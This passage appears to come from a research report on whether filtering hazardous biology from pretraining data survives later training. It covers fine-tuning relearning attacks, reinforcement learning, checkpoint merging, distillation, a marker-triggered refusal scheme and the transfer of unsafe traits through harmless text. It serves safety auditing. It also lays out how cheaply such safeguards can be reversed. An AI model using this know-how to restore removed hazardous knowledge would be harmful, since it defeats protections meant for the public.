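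Before the attack, the filtered models scored 34% to 35% on multiple choice and 24% to 27% on cloze, against 43% and 36% for the unfiltered model. The team shows the scores after the attack only as curves and describes the filtered models as resistant for the full 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues say of the same result that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, and they put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under 100 dollars. The team claims only that the models resisted up to the largest dose tested, 305 million tokens. It is safest not to treat that figure as a limit below which a later mix is harmless.

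The attack data closely matched the test, because it included the papers from which the makers of WMDP-Bio wrote the questions. When the team repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles on other subjects, the filtered models' scores did not change. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good text to be harder to get than compute, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

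A developer building a later mix doesn't have to look for the relevant papers, because its crawl of scientific papers may already contain them. Some developers might add them on purpose. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes continued pretraining on the same papers that O'Brien's team used for its attacks. The method puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence, then trains the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. For a 14-billion-weight model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio without the marker fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, and refusals were more precise when the model kept more of the hazardous knowledge.

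Lee and colleagues started from ordinary models that already knew the subject, so they did not test relearning. But if a developer applied their recipe to a filtered model, one pass through the papers would be about 150 million tokens, half the amount used in O'Brien's attack. The recipe assumes that the company keeps the weights and that users never get the marker. In an open-weight model, the recipe would restore what the filter had removed.

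### Relearning experiments from 2026

Two studies from 2026 trained filtered models until they caught up with unfiltered ones, to measure how much training that takes. This gives a better estimate than a test that stops at a fixed point.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out medical content, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology. Besides filtering whole documents, they filtered single tokens. With "loss masking", the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. With "removal", a placeholder replaces them.

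Token filtering caught much more medical text than document filtering. Only about 23% of documents in the corpus had no medical tokens, so a filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either discard much harmless text or let many medical passages through. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

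Then they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model, using whichever learning rate got there fastest. For comparison, they included a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training with a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

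This is hard to reconcile with O'Brien's result, in which document filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as post-training safeguards did. The studies differ in model size, subject and safeguard, and one measured test scores while the other measured how well the model predicts text. Rathi and Radford also found that the advantage of filtering over unlearning grows with model size, which may explain part of the difference. Still, their smaller figure is a reason not to assume that every filtered corpus gives a tenfold advantage.

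Two of their side experiments bear on later mixes. In one, they randomly flipped some of the filter's labels, so that some medical tokens got through and some harmless ones did not. When the filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective, and further errors did less damage. This suggests that the first bit of leaked text does the most harm. In the other, they delayed the filter until 40% of the way through training, which made it about ten times less effective. The unfiltered text came first here, the reverse of the auditor's problem, but the result shows that a developer cannot make up for an unfiltered start by filtering the later stages. They conclude from these results that a developer could train a removed subject back in fairly efficiently, and they suggest doing so on purpose to make a fully capable version for trusted users.

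Maiwald and colleagues ran their relearning experiment on protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of amino-acid sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on about 315 billion tokens each. One version of the corpus left out all 434,907 viral sequences, under 1% of the total. A stricter version also left out similar sequences from other organisms, almost 5% in all.

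They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens, which is 0.42% of the pretraining total. Every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins. The largest took between 3,000 and 5,000 steps, or about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens. The models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was about a tenth or less of the gap they had closed on viral ones.

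The model with 650 million weights recovered its performance on some virus groups sooner than on others. Performance on influenza A and most other human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first check, after about 130 million tokens. The viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens took longer, but only about a third of the computing that the slowest group needed. An average over everything the filter removed can hide how quickly a model regains the part that matters most.

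Training on permitted data also helped the protein models somewhat. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of tests. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better. O'Brien's team saw nothing comparable when it trained its models on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia articles are much less related to biothreats than proteins are to one another. It is unclear whether a later mix full of permitted biology could do the same for a language model, though the 3.9 million documents that the weak filter let through did not have that effect.

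| Study | Models | Subject removed | Training on the removed subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | Biothreat proxy knowledge | 305 million tokens | Resistant for the whole run, by the team's account |
| Rathi and Radford | Language, 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Until parity | Token removal lasted longest |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.31 billion tokens | Parity at every size |

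### Do larger models relearn more easily?

The two 2026 studies appear to disagree. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows with model size.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team counts. Rathi and Radford followed the usual rule for efficient training and gave larger models more text, so their largest model probably read about 30 times as much as their smallest. A smaller share of that larger total can still be more tokens. Maiwald's team trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so a larger share always means more tokens.

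Maiwald's team expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did learn faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. In still bigger models, faster learning could plausibly outweigh the gap. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a very capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past a filter. None of the models in these three studies has more than 6.9 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about models many times larger.

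### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. The long-context stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model included about 34 billion tokens of scientific papers. Suppose a developer filtered its pretraining corpus for biothreat proxy knowledge, then added a long-context mix of that size without filtering it. If 1% of the paper text were on the filtered subject, the model would read

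34 billion × 0.01 = 340 million tokens

on that subject. This is slightly more than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's fine-tuning attack, the largest dose that team tried.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true share depends on the collection. A crawl of physics and computer science papers would probably contain much less, and a medical crawl could contain more. In a mix as large as the 839 billion tokens that DeepSeek added for V3.1, about one token in 2,750 would give the same dose.

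However, equal token counts can have different effects, and the biggest difference here is how concentrated the hazardous text is. In the fine-tuning attack, each step used about 33,000 tokens, all on the subject. O'Brien's annealing steps used 4.2 million tokens each. If the long-context stage used steps of that size, each would contain only about 14,000 tokens on the subject, and most of each weight update would come from the other text. The model would probably learn less from each hazardous token than it did in the attack.

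The text would also be less relevant. O'Brien's attack used papers on the subject that experts had picked, including the sources of the test questions. A random 1% of a crawl would include reviews, veterinary reports and papers that mention a virus in passing. However, all 340 million tokens would be new to the model, whereas the attack trained on about 150 million tokens twice.

A later training stage could, however, teach more per token than O'Brien's attack did if it used a higher learning rate. Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model began its mid-training at about ten times that attack's rate. Rathi and Radford's highest rate for their largest model was 25 times O'Brien's, although rates are not exactly comparable between different designs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might work better than theirs.

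O'Brien's team tested its models straight after the attack, but a long-context stage is followed by post-training, which could remove some of the restored knowledge. The protein study by Maiwald's team offers a little evidence that it would not. After recovery, the team trained its largest model further on laboratory measurements, and the model still matched the unfiltered one on both viral and non-viral proteins.

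The models also differ in size, at 32 billion weights against 6.9 billion, and the experiments don't settle which way size changes the result. Nobody can calculate the combined effect of these differences, so the example shows only that a fairly ordinary long-context stage could deliver a dose in the range where researchers have stopped testing, not that the filter would fail.

The 1% is the easiest number to improve, because a developer that has already built a filter for pretraining can run it over the later mix and count the tokens it flags. O'Brien's team ran its blocklist over the annealing mix and its classifier over the documents the blocklist flagged, which took about 0.02% of the computing used for training.

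## Can post-training and reinforcement learning teach filtered knowledge?

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model facts that a filter removed from its pretraining data, because it trains the model to reproduce answers written by someone else. Reinforcement learning with only a pass-or-fail score mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. It can add more if the model's input includes documents during training, or if the developer mixes reference answers in with the model's own attempts. Nobody appears to have run reinforcement learning on a thoroughly filtered language model, so the evidence on that case, which matters most to an auditor, is indirect.

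In pretraining and mid-training, the model learns to predict nearly all the text it reads. In post-training, some text serves only as input, and the loss (the number that training minimizes) covers the rest. A loss mask marks each token 1 if the model trains to produce it, or 0 if the model only reads it. A hazardous sentence's effect on the weights depends heavily on how its tokens are marked.

### Supervised fine-tuning

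A fine-tuning example consists of a question *q* and an answer *a*. The usual loss is

loss = −Σₜ log π(*aₜ* | *q*, *a*₁ … *aₜ*₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. The question has no term of its own. If an expert pastes a paragraph from a virology paper into the question, the model only reads it. If the same paragraph is in the answer, the model trains on it token by token, as it would in pretraining.

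Fine-tuning sets are large enough that they could teach a model filtered knowledge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a set of 871,000 examples and 7.23 billion tokens for one recent open model. The 305 million tokens in O'Brien's fine-tuning attack would be about 4% of that set's tokens.

Researchers disagree about how well supervised fine-tuning teaches facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls it "a poor vehicle for injecting new knowledge" because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably, and fine-tuning is short. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the base model could not answer any questions about the new material. Fine-tuning taught it to reproduce specific answers but did not reliably connect the facts to the rest of its knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) adds that training on unknown facts makes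 a model forget some facts it knew.

These objections concern how well a model learns, and they should reassure an auditor only a little. A model that recalls a dangerous fact only when the question resembles the training example has still learned it. A developer who buys expert answers on one subject probably gets many examples that cover the same facts, and a general fine-tuning set lacks that repetition.

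Ordinary fine-tuning data does not seem to undo a filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford instruction-tuned their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models on general multiple-choice questions, and the models still scored close to chance on two medical exams. After chat training, the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

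Post-training data about the filtered subject has more effect. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered protein model on the same mix of laboratory measurements, some of them from viral proteins, and scored each model by how well its predictions ranked the measured effects of mutations. On viral proteins held out of training, the filtered model's rank correlation was 0.116 below the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 0.063 below it afterward, so fine-tuning closed a little under half of the gap.

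### Preference pairs

In preference training the model reads a prompt *x* with a better answer *w* and a worse answer *l*. A common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss

loss = −log σ(β[*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)])

Here *r*(*y*) is the log of the ratio between the model's current probability of giving answer *y* and its probability before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Training makes the model favour the better answer over the worse one by more than it did before.

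Preference tuning trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. It can therefore teach a fact in the better answer the same way supervised fine-tuning does. Making the worse answer less likely is an unusual way to teach a fact, but the update still depends on that answer's text. Olmo 3's developers deliberately left the worse answers unfiltered, so an auditor would have to read both answers in each pair.

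### Which words reinforcement learning trains

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the answer. The model attempts a task several times, software scores each attempt, and the training compares the scores. A widely used method, GRPO, computes an advantage for each attempt *i*:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An attempt that did better than the group's average gets a positive advantage. The weights θ then move in this direction, called the policy gradient:

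Δθ ∝ Σₜ *mₜ* × *A* × ∇ log π(*yₜ* | *cₜ*)

*yₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *cₜ* is everything before it: the task, any files, the results of tool calls and the model's earlier tokens. ∇ log π is the change to the weights that would make that token more likely in that context, and *mₜ* is the loss mask. After a good attempt, training makes each token the model wrote a little more likely in the same context, and after a bad one, a little less likely.

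*Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) defines the mask as 1 for tokens that the model generated and 0 for external tokens. Suppose a model reads a 60-token question, writes a 10-token search query, receives a 2,000-token web page, reasons for 300 tokens and answers in 30. Only 340 of the 2,400 tokens have a loss term. The web page is part of *cₜ*, so it affects the update, but the model isn't trained to produce it.

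Developers mask the retrieved page to improve performance, not for safety. Without the mask, some of the training would go toward teaching the model to generate the retrieved text. In *Search-R1* (2025), a recipe for training models to answer questions with a search engine, a model with 7 billion weights consistently did better when trained with the mask.

Some newer recipes give up part of this protection. *ECHO* (2026) adds a small loss on what a computer terminal prints in response to the model's commands, so that the model learns to predict the results of its actions. At a loss weight of 0.1, performance levelled off or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed. *Model What Matters* (2026) also adds a loss on the environment's responses during reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) does something similar in supervised fine-tuning by changing only the loss mask. The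 data files are the same for the masked and unmasked versions, so an auditor needs to see the mask as well.

### How much can a pass-or-fail score teach?

If an attempt passes with probability *p*, its score carries

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1% it is 0.08 bits, and when the model always fails it is zero.

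The scores used in reinforcement learning carry little information in total. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each takes in at most 320,000 bits. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which made 5.3 million attempts, the limit is 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. By the same reasoning, if the software had scored all 768,000 answers in Olmo 3's 32B run as pass or fail, the scores would have carried at most 96 kilobytes. The papers in O'Brien's attack contain about 150 million tokens, which even at one bit each would hold roughly 200 times as much information as those scores.

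Longer tasks give less information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord guesses that a task at the edge of OpenAI's o3's ability takes about a million output tokens. A pass or fail at the end then gives less than one bit per million tokens. More detailed scoring raises the limit slightly. A rubric of 20 yes-or-no items, added up into one score, has 21 possible values and so carries at most 4.4 bits.

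Yet reinforcement learning often produces large gains. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, suggests that this is because the few bits it provides are well targeted. Pretraining uses its information to predict every word, while the reward measures only success at the task. On this view, reinforcement learning can make small, precise changes to a capable model but cannot teach it something that takes a great many bits, such as a language. A body of virology knowledge would presumably be more like a language in this respect.

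### Why restated text escapes the bound

The one-bit limit applies to the score. The update to the weights also depends on everything else in the episode:

Δθ = *f*(θ, *x*, *D*, *y*, *R*)

where *x* is the task, *D* is any document the model read, *y* is the model's own text and *R* is the reward. If there is no document and the task is an ordinary question, *y* comes from the model itself and *R* is almost the only new information. If the model has read a document, *y* can contain facts that were never in the weights. When the model writes "the paper reports that…" and goes on to succeed, those words have a mask of 1 and the training reinforces them. The score is still one bit, but it now acts on a passage that may contain thousands.

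Some training recipes encourage this. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence the model restates from them, partly to improve its "capability for knowledge integration". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that can search the web during training and summarizes its own work when its context fills up. The final reward applies to all the tokens the model wrote, including the summaries.

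Restating a document is still a weak way to memorise it, and mostly makes the model better at copying. Training on a token pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. With the document in view, the next word of a copied sentence might have a probability of 99%, so the push is 0.01. Without the document, a model that had never seen the fact might give the word a probability of 0.1%, and the push would be 0.999, about a hundred times larger.

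A translation experiment fits this account. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on varieties of Romansh, a small Swiss language, with reference material in the input. For one model, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.60 and reinforcement learning 0.52 on the varieties used in training. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.46 without the reference material, which suggests that it had stored much of the language in its weights. Reinforcement learning did better on languages that neither method had used in training, but that advantage depended on text in the input.

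Knowledge moves into the weights much more readily when a model writes with the document in view and then trains on that text without the document. Researchers do this deliberately and call it context distillation. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests it with documents full of random codes that no model could already know. Training the student, which can't see the document, on text from a model that can consistently worked better than training it on its own attempts, presumably because a student that has never seen the codes rarely writes them. A developer could do the same by accident, by saving good answers from a search environment and using them as fine-tuning data without the search results. Most of that risk is part of the general risk of training on model-written data.

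### What an environment contains

A corpus audit covers documents, but a reinforcement-learning environment also gives the model tools to work with. Cursor's includes a codebase, a container for running programs, a shell, a search tool and web access. The table shows where each part normally ends up.

| Part of the environment | Where it goes | Loss term? | How its content could reach the weights |
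|---|---|---|---|
| Task text and files | Model's input | No | The model restates it |
| Reference answer | Scoring software | No | Through the score, or directly if the recipe inserts it as an attempt |
| Scoring rubric | Scoring software | No | Through which attempts win |
| Web pages and tool output | Model's input | Usually no | The model restates it, or the recipe unmasks it |
| Bought expert data | Input, scoring software or training target | Only as a target | All of the routes above |
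| The model's own words | Model's output | Yes | Directly |

Live web pages are the hardest to audit, because a page may have changed or disappeared since the model read it. Unless the developer logged every page, nobody can reconstruct what the model saw. Bought data is also easy to miss, because the same expert-written solution can serve as a hidden reference answer in one run and a fine-tuning target in the next.

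Post-training data can be very specific. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how capable a misuser could make OpenAI's gpt-oss by training it on public biology question sets, in-house sets, a set made with an outside biosecurity firm, and exercises that another model had helped write. One of the public sets was WMDP, the source of the test that O'Brien's team used to measure biothreat proxy knowledge. After such training, a high WMDP score would be weak evidence of what the model knows beyond the test.

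Even datasets with unrelated names can share content. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training datasets often overlap and pass leaked test questions on to datasets derived from them. Developers publish little about their reinforcement learning environments. For example, the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning but does not list what the environments contained.

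A developer could cover much of this route by running its hazardous-data filter on every token with a mask of 1. For Olmo 3's 32B run, that would mean filtering roughly 8 to 11 billion tokens of the model's own answers, either during training or from saved transcripts.

### New facts or old ones?

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models by asking them factual questions and rewarding correct answers, without letting them consult documents or reason first. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training, so any gains on the test could not have come from learning the answers in that training. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions.

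| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, before | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| After preference training | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| SimpleQA, before | 5.4% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| SimpleQA, after reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

The models seem to have known many of the Natural Questions answers already. After reinforcement learning, they did as well in one or two tries as they had in 16 or 32 before. Given 256 tries, the original model could usually produce the facts that training had brought out. Even on questions the original model missed in all 128 tries, the trained model got 6% to 13% right. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning unlocks existing knowledge and does not add new knowledge.

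On SimpleQA, where the models almost never knew the answer, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, and the same would probably be true of a subject that a filter had removed completely. But filters miss some documents, and even a few could leave the model with knowledge too weak for a test on the base model to detect, which reinforcement learning is good at strengthening.

Reinforcement learning can draw out memorised knowledge even when it trains on a different subject. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, rewarded models for correct answers to harmless factual questions. The models then revealed more of the email addresses they had memorised earlier, although the reinforcement-learning data contained no personal information. The absolute effect was largest in the biggest of the three models, which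 had 671 billion weights. An auditor could therefore find nothing dangerous in the reinforcement-learning data even though training on it had made the model more dangerous.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. They gave the same answers and rewards to two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the later one rose from 13.5% to as much as 80% on arithmetic word problems, while the earlier one never got above 9.5%. These are the best of 16 runs, and the average gains were only 4.5 points for the later checkpoint and 0.6 for the earlier one. Even so, the ability must have come from the model and not from the reward, and a small amount of mid-training changed how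 much of it reinforcement learning could bring out.

Two other teams claim more for reinforcement learning. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model facts from 776 documents that were new to it. Plain reinforcement learning fails here because every attempt is wrong, so all attempts get the same reward and every advantage is zero. The team therefore added a correct reference answer to each group of attempts and trained the model directly on it, weighted by how much better it scored. They applied this method after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. On simple recall, it did about as well as fine-tuning alone, and it did substantially better on questions that combined several facts or required an inference.

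The result agrees with the information bound. The model had written the reference answers earlier with the documents in view, and then trained on them without the documents. The new facts therefore reached the model through the text of those answers, much as in context distillation. The reward determined how strongly the model was trained on each answer.

During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose on held-out coding tasks. Cursor takes this as a sign that the training did more than make the model choose its existing solutions more often. That may well be right for coding, where a model can combine known steps in new ways. The rising scores are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can teach facts, because a model can't learn what a particular experiment measured by recombining what it already knows.

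### Has anyone tested a filtered model?

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model filtered knowledge. O'Brien's, Maiwald's and Rathi's teams all fine-tuned filtered models, though O'Brien's team skipped formal instruction tuning because its tests only needed answers to single questions. None of the three teams used reinforcement learning to try to restore the filtered knowledge.

OpenAI ran the closest test of this question. It had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then ran more reinforcement learning on the larger model, using the biology data described above and a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests. The team attributes the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability, some of which may be better searching. On most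 tests, the model still scored below OpenAI's o3.

The gpt-oss result is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can undo a filter, because the filter may not have done much. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, after giving both the same training against refusals. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI suggests that a misuser might therefore gain little from extra pretraining on biology. But the half of the biology text that remained may have been enough to learn from, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning could undo a stronger filter.

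Other researchers could run the missing experiment on O'Brien's published filtered models. They could train one copy on biothreat proxy questions with only a pass-or-fail score, a second with a search tool that returns the relevant papers, and a third with reference answers mixed in with its own attempts, then test all three without documents. Giving an unfiltered copy the same training would show how much of any gain came from practice at answering exam questions. If the studies above are a good guide, the first copy would barely improve and the third would improve most, but the second is hard to predict.

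## What does a model inherit from the training of other models?

A model can inherit hazardous knowledge from another model even when its developer filtered every document in its own corpus. This happens most reliably when the developer starts from the other model's weights, which already hold whatever that model learned from a corpus the developer may never have seen. Merging checkpoints passes on part of that knowledge. Training on another model's output passes on the knowledge that appears in the generated text, though the developer can catch much of it by running the same filter on that text. A model that only selects or scores data contributes almost no knowledge.

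If a developer starts from another company's checkpoint, the text that the model claim covers (*T*) includes everything that company trained it on. If the developer instead trains on text that another model generated, *T* includes only the generated text, but that model was trained on documents that an audit of *T* would miss.

### Starting from another model's weights

When a company downloads an open-weight model and continues its pretraining, an audit of the company's own data covers only the later training. That training is unlikely to erase what the model learned earlier, since even deliberate unlearning rarely does.

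In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, released its coding model Composer 2. The launch announcement did not mention that the model began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and reading the model's name in an outgoing request, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson soon confirmed the link, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake.

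Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly closed the gap that Fynn happened to find. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access to Kimi K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued the pretraining of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a mix that emphasised code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor chose the base model by testing its coding knowledge, its ability to track state and how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and by considering how efficiently it would run. Cursor does not list Moonshot's training data among its criteria.

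An auditor could examine all of Cursor's code mix and every one of its reinforcement-learning environments, correctly find nothing hazardous in them, and still miss everything Moonshot trained on. Most of the outside text that shaped Composer 2 probably came through Moonshot, even though Robinson put Kimi's share of the total compute at about a quarter, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute on the model's own attempts. Even the extra layers that Cursor initialised from scratch to make the model run faster learned from the inherited model, since Cursor trained them to match the main model's predictions.

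The argument over Composer 2 was about credit, licences and Chinese technology, not dangerous knowledge, but a safety claim would fail in the same way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of the next version, names the same Kimi checkpoint. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, lists that version's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. A customer who wanted assurance about Composer 2.5's whole training history would have to ask Moonshot about the checkpoint and Cursor about the later training.

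### Merging checkpoints

Developers can also average two checkpoints, weight by weight. Suppose *A* and *B* are the weights of two models that both started from a parent *P*. Then

merged = *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B* = *P* + *α*(*A* − *P*) + (1 − *α*)(*B* − *P*)

where *α* is the share given to *A*. If *B* trained on hazardous text after leaving the parent, the merged model contains a scaled-down copy of whatever that training changed. If the parent itself trained on such text, the merged model inherits that part at full strength.

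It is hard to predict how much of a checkpoint's knowledge survives when its weights are averaged with another's, because a model's answers don't vary in proportion to its weights. This uncertainty matters for an audit when one of the checkpoints comes from another team or company, whose training data the auditor has not seen. The merge in Olmo 3's mid-training avoids the problem because both runs used the same data.

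Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by fine-tuning a copy of one of O'Brien's filtered models on the removed papers, then averaging the copy's weights with the original's at several values of *α*. Scores on WMDP-Bio would show how quickly the knowledge fades as the clean model's share grows. Until someone runs this test, an auditor should probably treat a merged model as having trained on everything that any of its parents trained on.

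### Training on another model's output

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. Hard distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, with the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. Soft distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ *P*(*v* | *cₜ*) log *S*(*v* | *cₜ*)

Here *P* is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *S* is the student's, and *cₜ* is the text so far. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

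Hard distillation trains a student model on text the teacher wrote, so a filter can find hazardous passages in it. Soft distillation also trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which text filters don't check. If a harmless sentence stops just before a dangerous term, the teacher may still give that term the highest probability.

Developers now put a great deal of model-written text into pretraining. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean and English model, names the model that wrote each synthetic dataset. Mistral-Nemo wrote about 1 trillion of the 3.46 trillion pretraining tokens, using high-quality web pages as sources. If one in 10,000 of those tokens concerned a filtered subject, the new model would train on 100 million such tokens, about a third as many as in O'Brien's fine-tuning attack. This rate is hypothetical, and the real one should be lower if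 the original pages were clean, because a model that rewrites a page works mostly from the page. A model that answers open questions draws on its own training, so it can add more facts.

If an outside model writes new text after the developer has filtered the raw web pages, the developer needs to filter the new text too. This second pass may catch less, because a plain-language version of a dangerous passage would contain fewer of the rare scientific terms on a blocklist like O'Brien's.

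### Does a student regain what its own corpus lacked?

A translation model trained on another model's output can reproduce original translations that it never saw. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small "student" models on a larger model's translations instead of the original ones. Compared with models of the same size trained on the original data, the students reproduced that data word for word 3.4% more often. They also hallucinated more and showed 57% more extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the whole memorised output from only part of the input.

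In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), by contrast, distilled language models memorised much less training data than models given standard fine-tuning, and what they did memorise was mostly easy to memorise. Slightly more memorised text passed from teacher to student in hard distillation than in soft. At least for memorised text, then, the probability tables used in soft distillation don't seem to leak more in practice than the teacher's generated text does.

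Both studies count how often a model recites particular examples, which is what matters for privacy and copyright. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) similarly argues that a teacher able to recite its training data exposes every student to that data. But a teacher can pass on hazardous knowledge by explaining a laboratory method in its own words, without reciting any sentence from a paper. A low memorisation rate would therefore not rule out that a student had learned the method.

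*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) is closer to the auditor's question, though it starts from a teacher that seems not to have the knowledge. The researchers suppressed a capability in a trained model, such as the use of Korean, and then trained a randomly initialised student to match that model's predictions. In the Korean experiment, half of the student's training data was Korean, but its targets came from a teacher that no longer used the language properly. They then compared how fast different models relearned the capability, including one that had never trained on it, and found that distillation made the suppression harder to reverse.

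A student model seems to pick up what its teacher expresses, and much less of the knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't appear in its output. A teacher's refusals therefore offer some protection, but a teacher that answers biology questions freely would pass those answers on to the student. Starting a student from the teacher's weights would pass on the suppressed knowledge too.

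None of these studies paired a filtered student with an unfiltered teacher and then tested the student on the filtered subject. This would be easy to test with O'Brien's models. An unfiltered model could write a large set of general science answers. One copy of a filtered model could then train on all of them, and another copy only on those left after the developer's filter had removed the hazardous ones. The difference between the two students would show what filtering the generated text achieves. I suspect the filter would remove most of the risk, because in hard distillation the student gets facts from the teacher only through text.

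### Traits that pass through harmless text

A model can also inherit behaviour from training data that doesn't display it. *Imprinting* (2026) describes distillation from three teacher variants: one that accepts harmful requests, one that avoids them and the unmodified base model. The researchers gathered 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and kept only those that every variant could answer correctly. They then trained each student on one teacher's correct answers to these questions. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals, yet distillation could still shift the student's behaviour.

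*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests that the pattern of which prompts survive filtering might itself carry a trait from teacher to student. An auditor who checked each remaining example would not see it. In three conditions, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the output of a teacher with an unsafe bias, leaving 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts, respectively. It removed at most 3 of 400 items from each control. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The expected correlation appeared in 8 of 10 conditions, which could be chance (*p* = 0.109), and the trait still passed to larger students when the filter kept most of the data.

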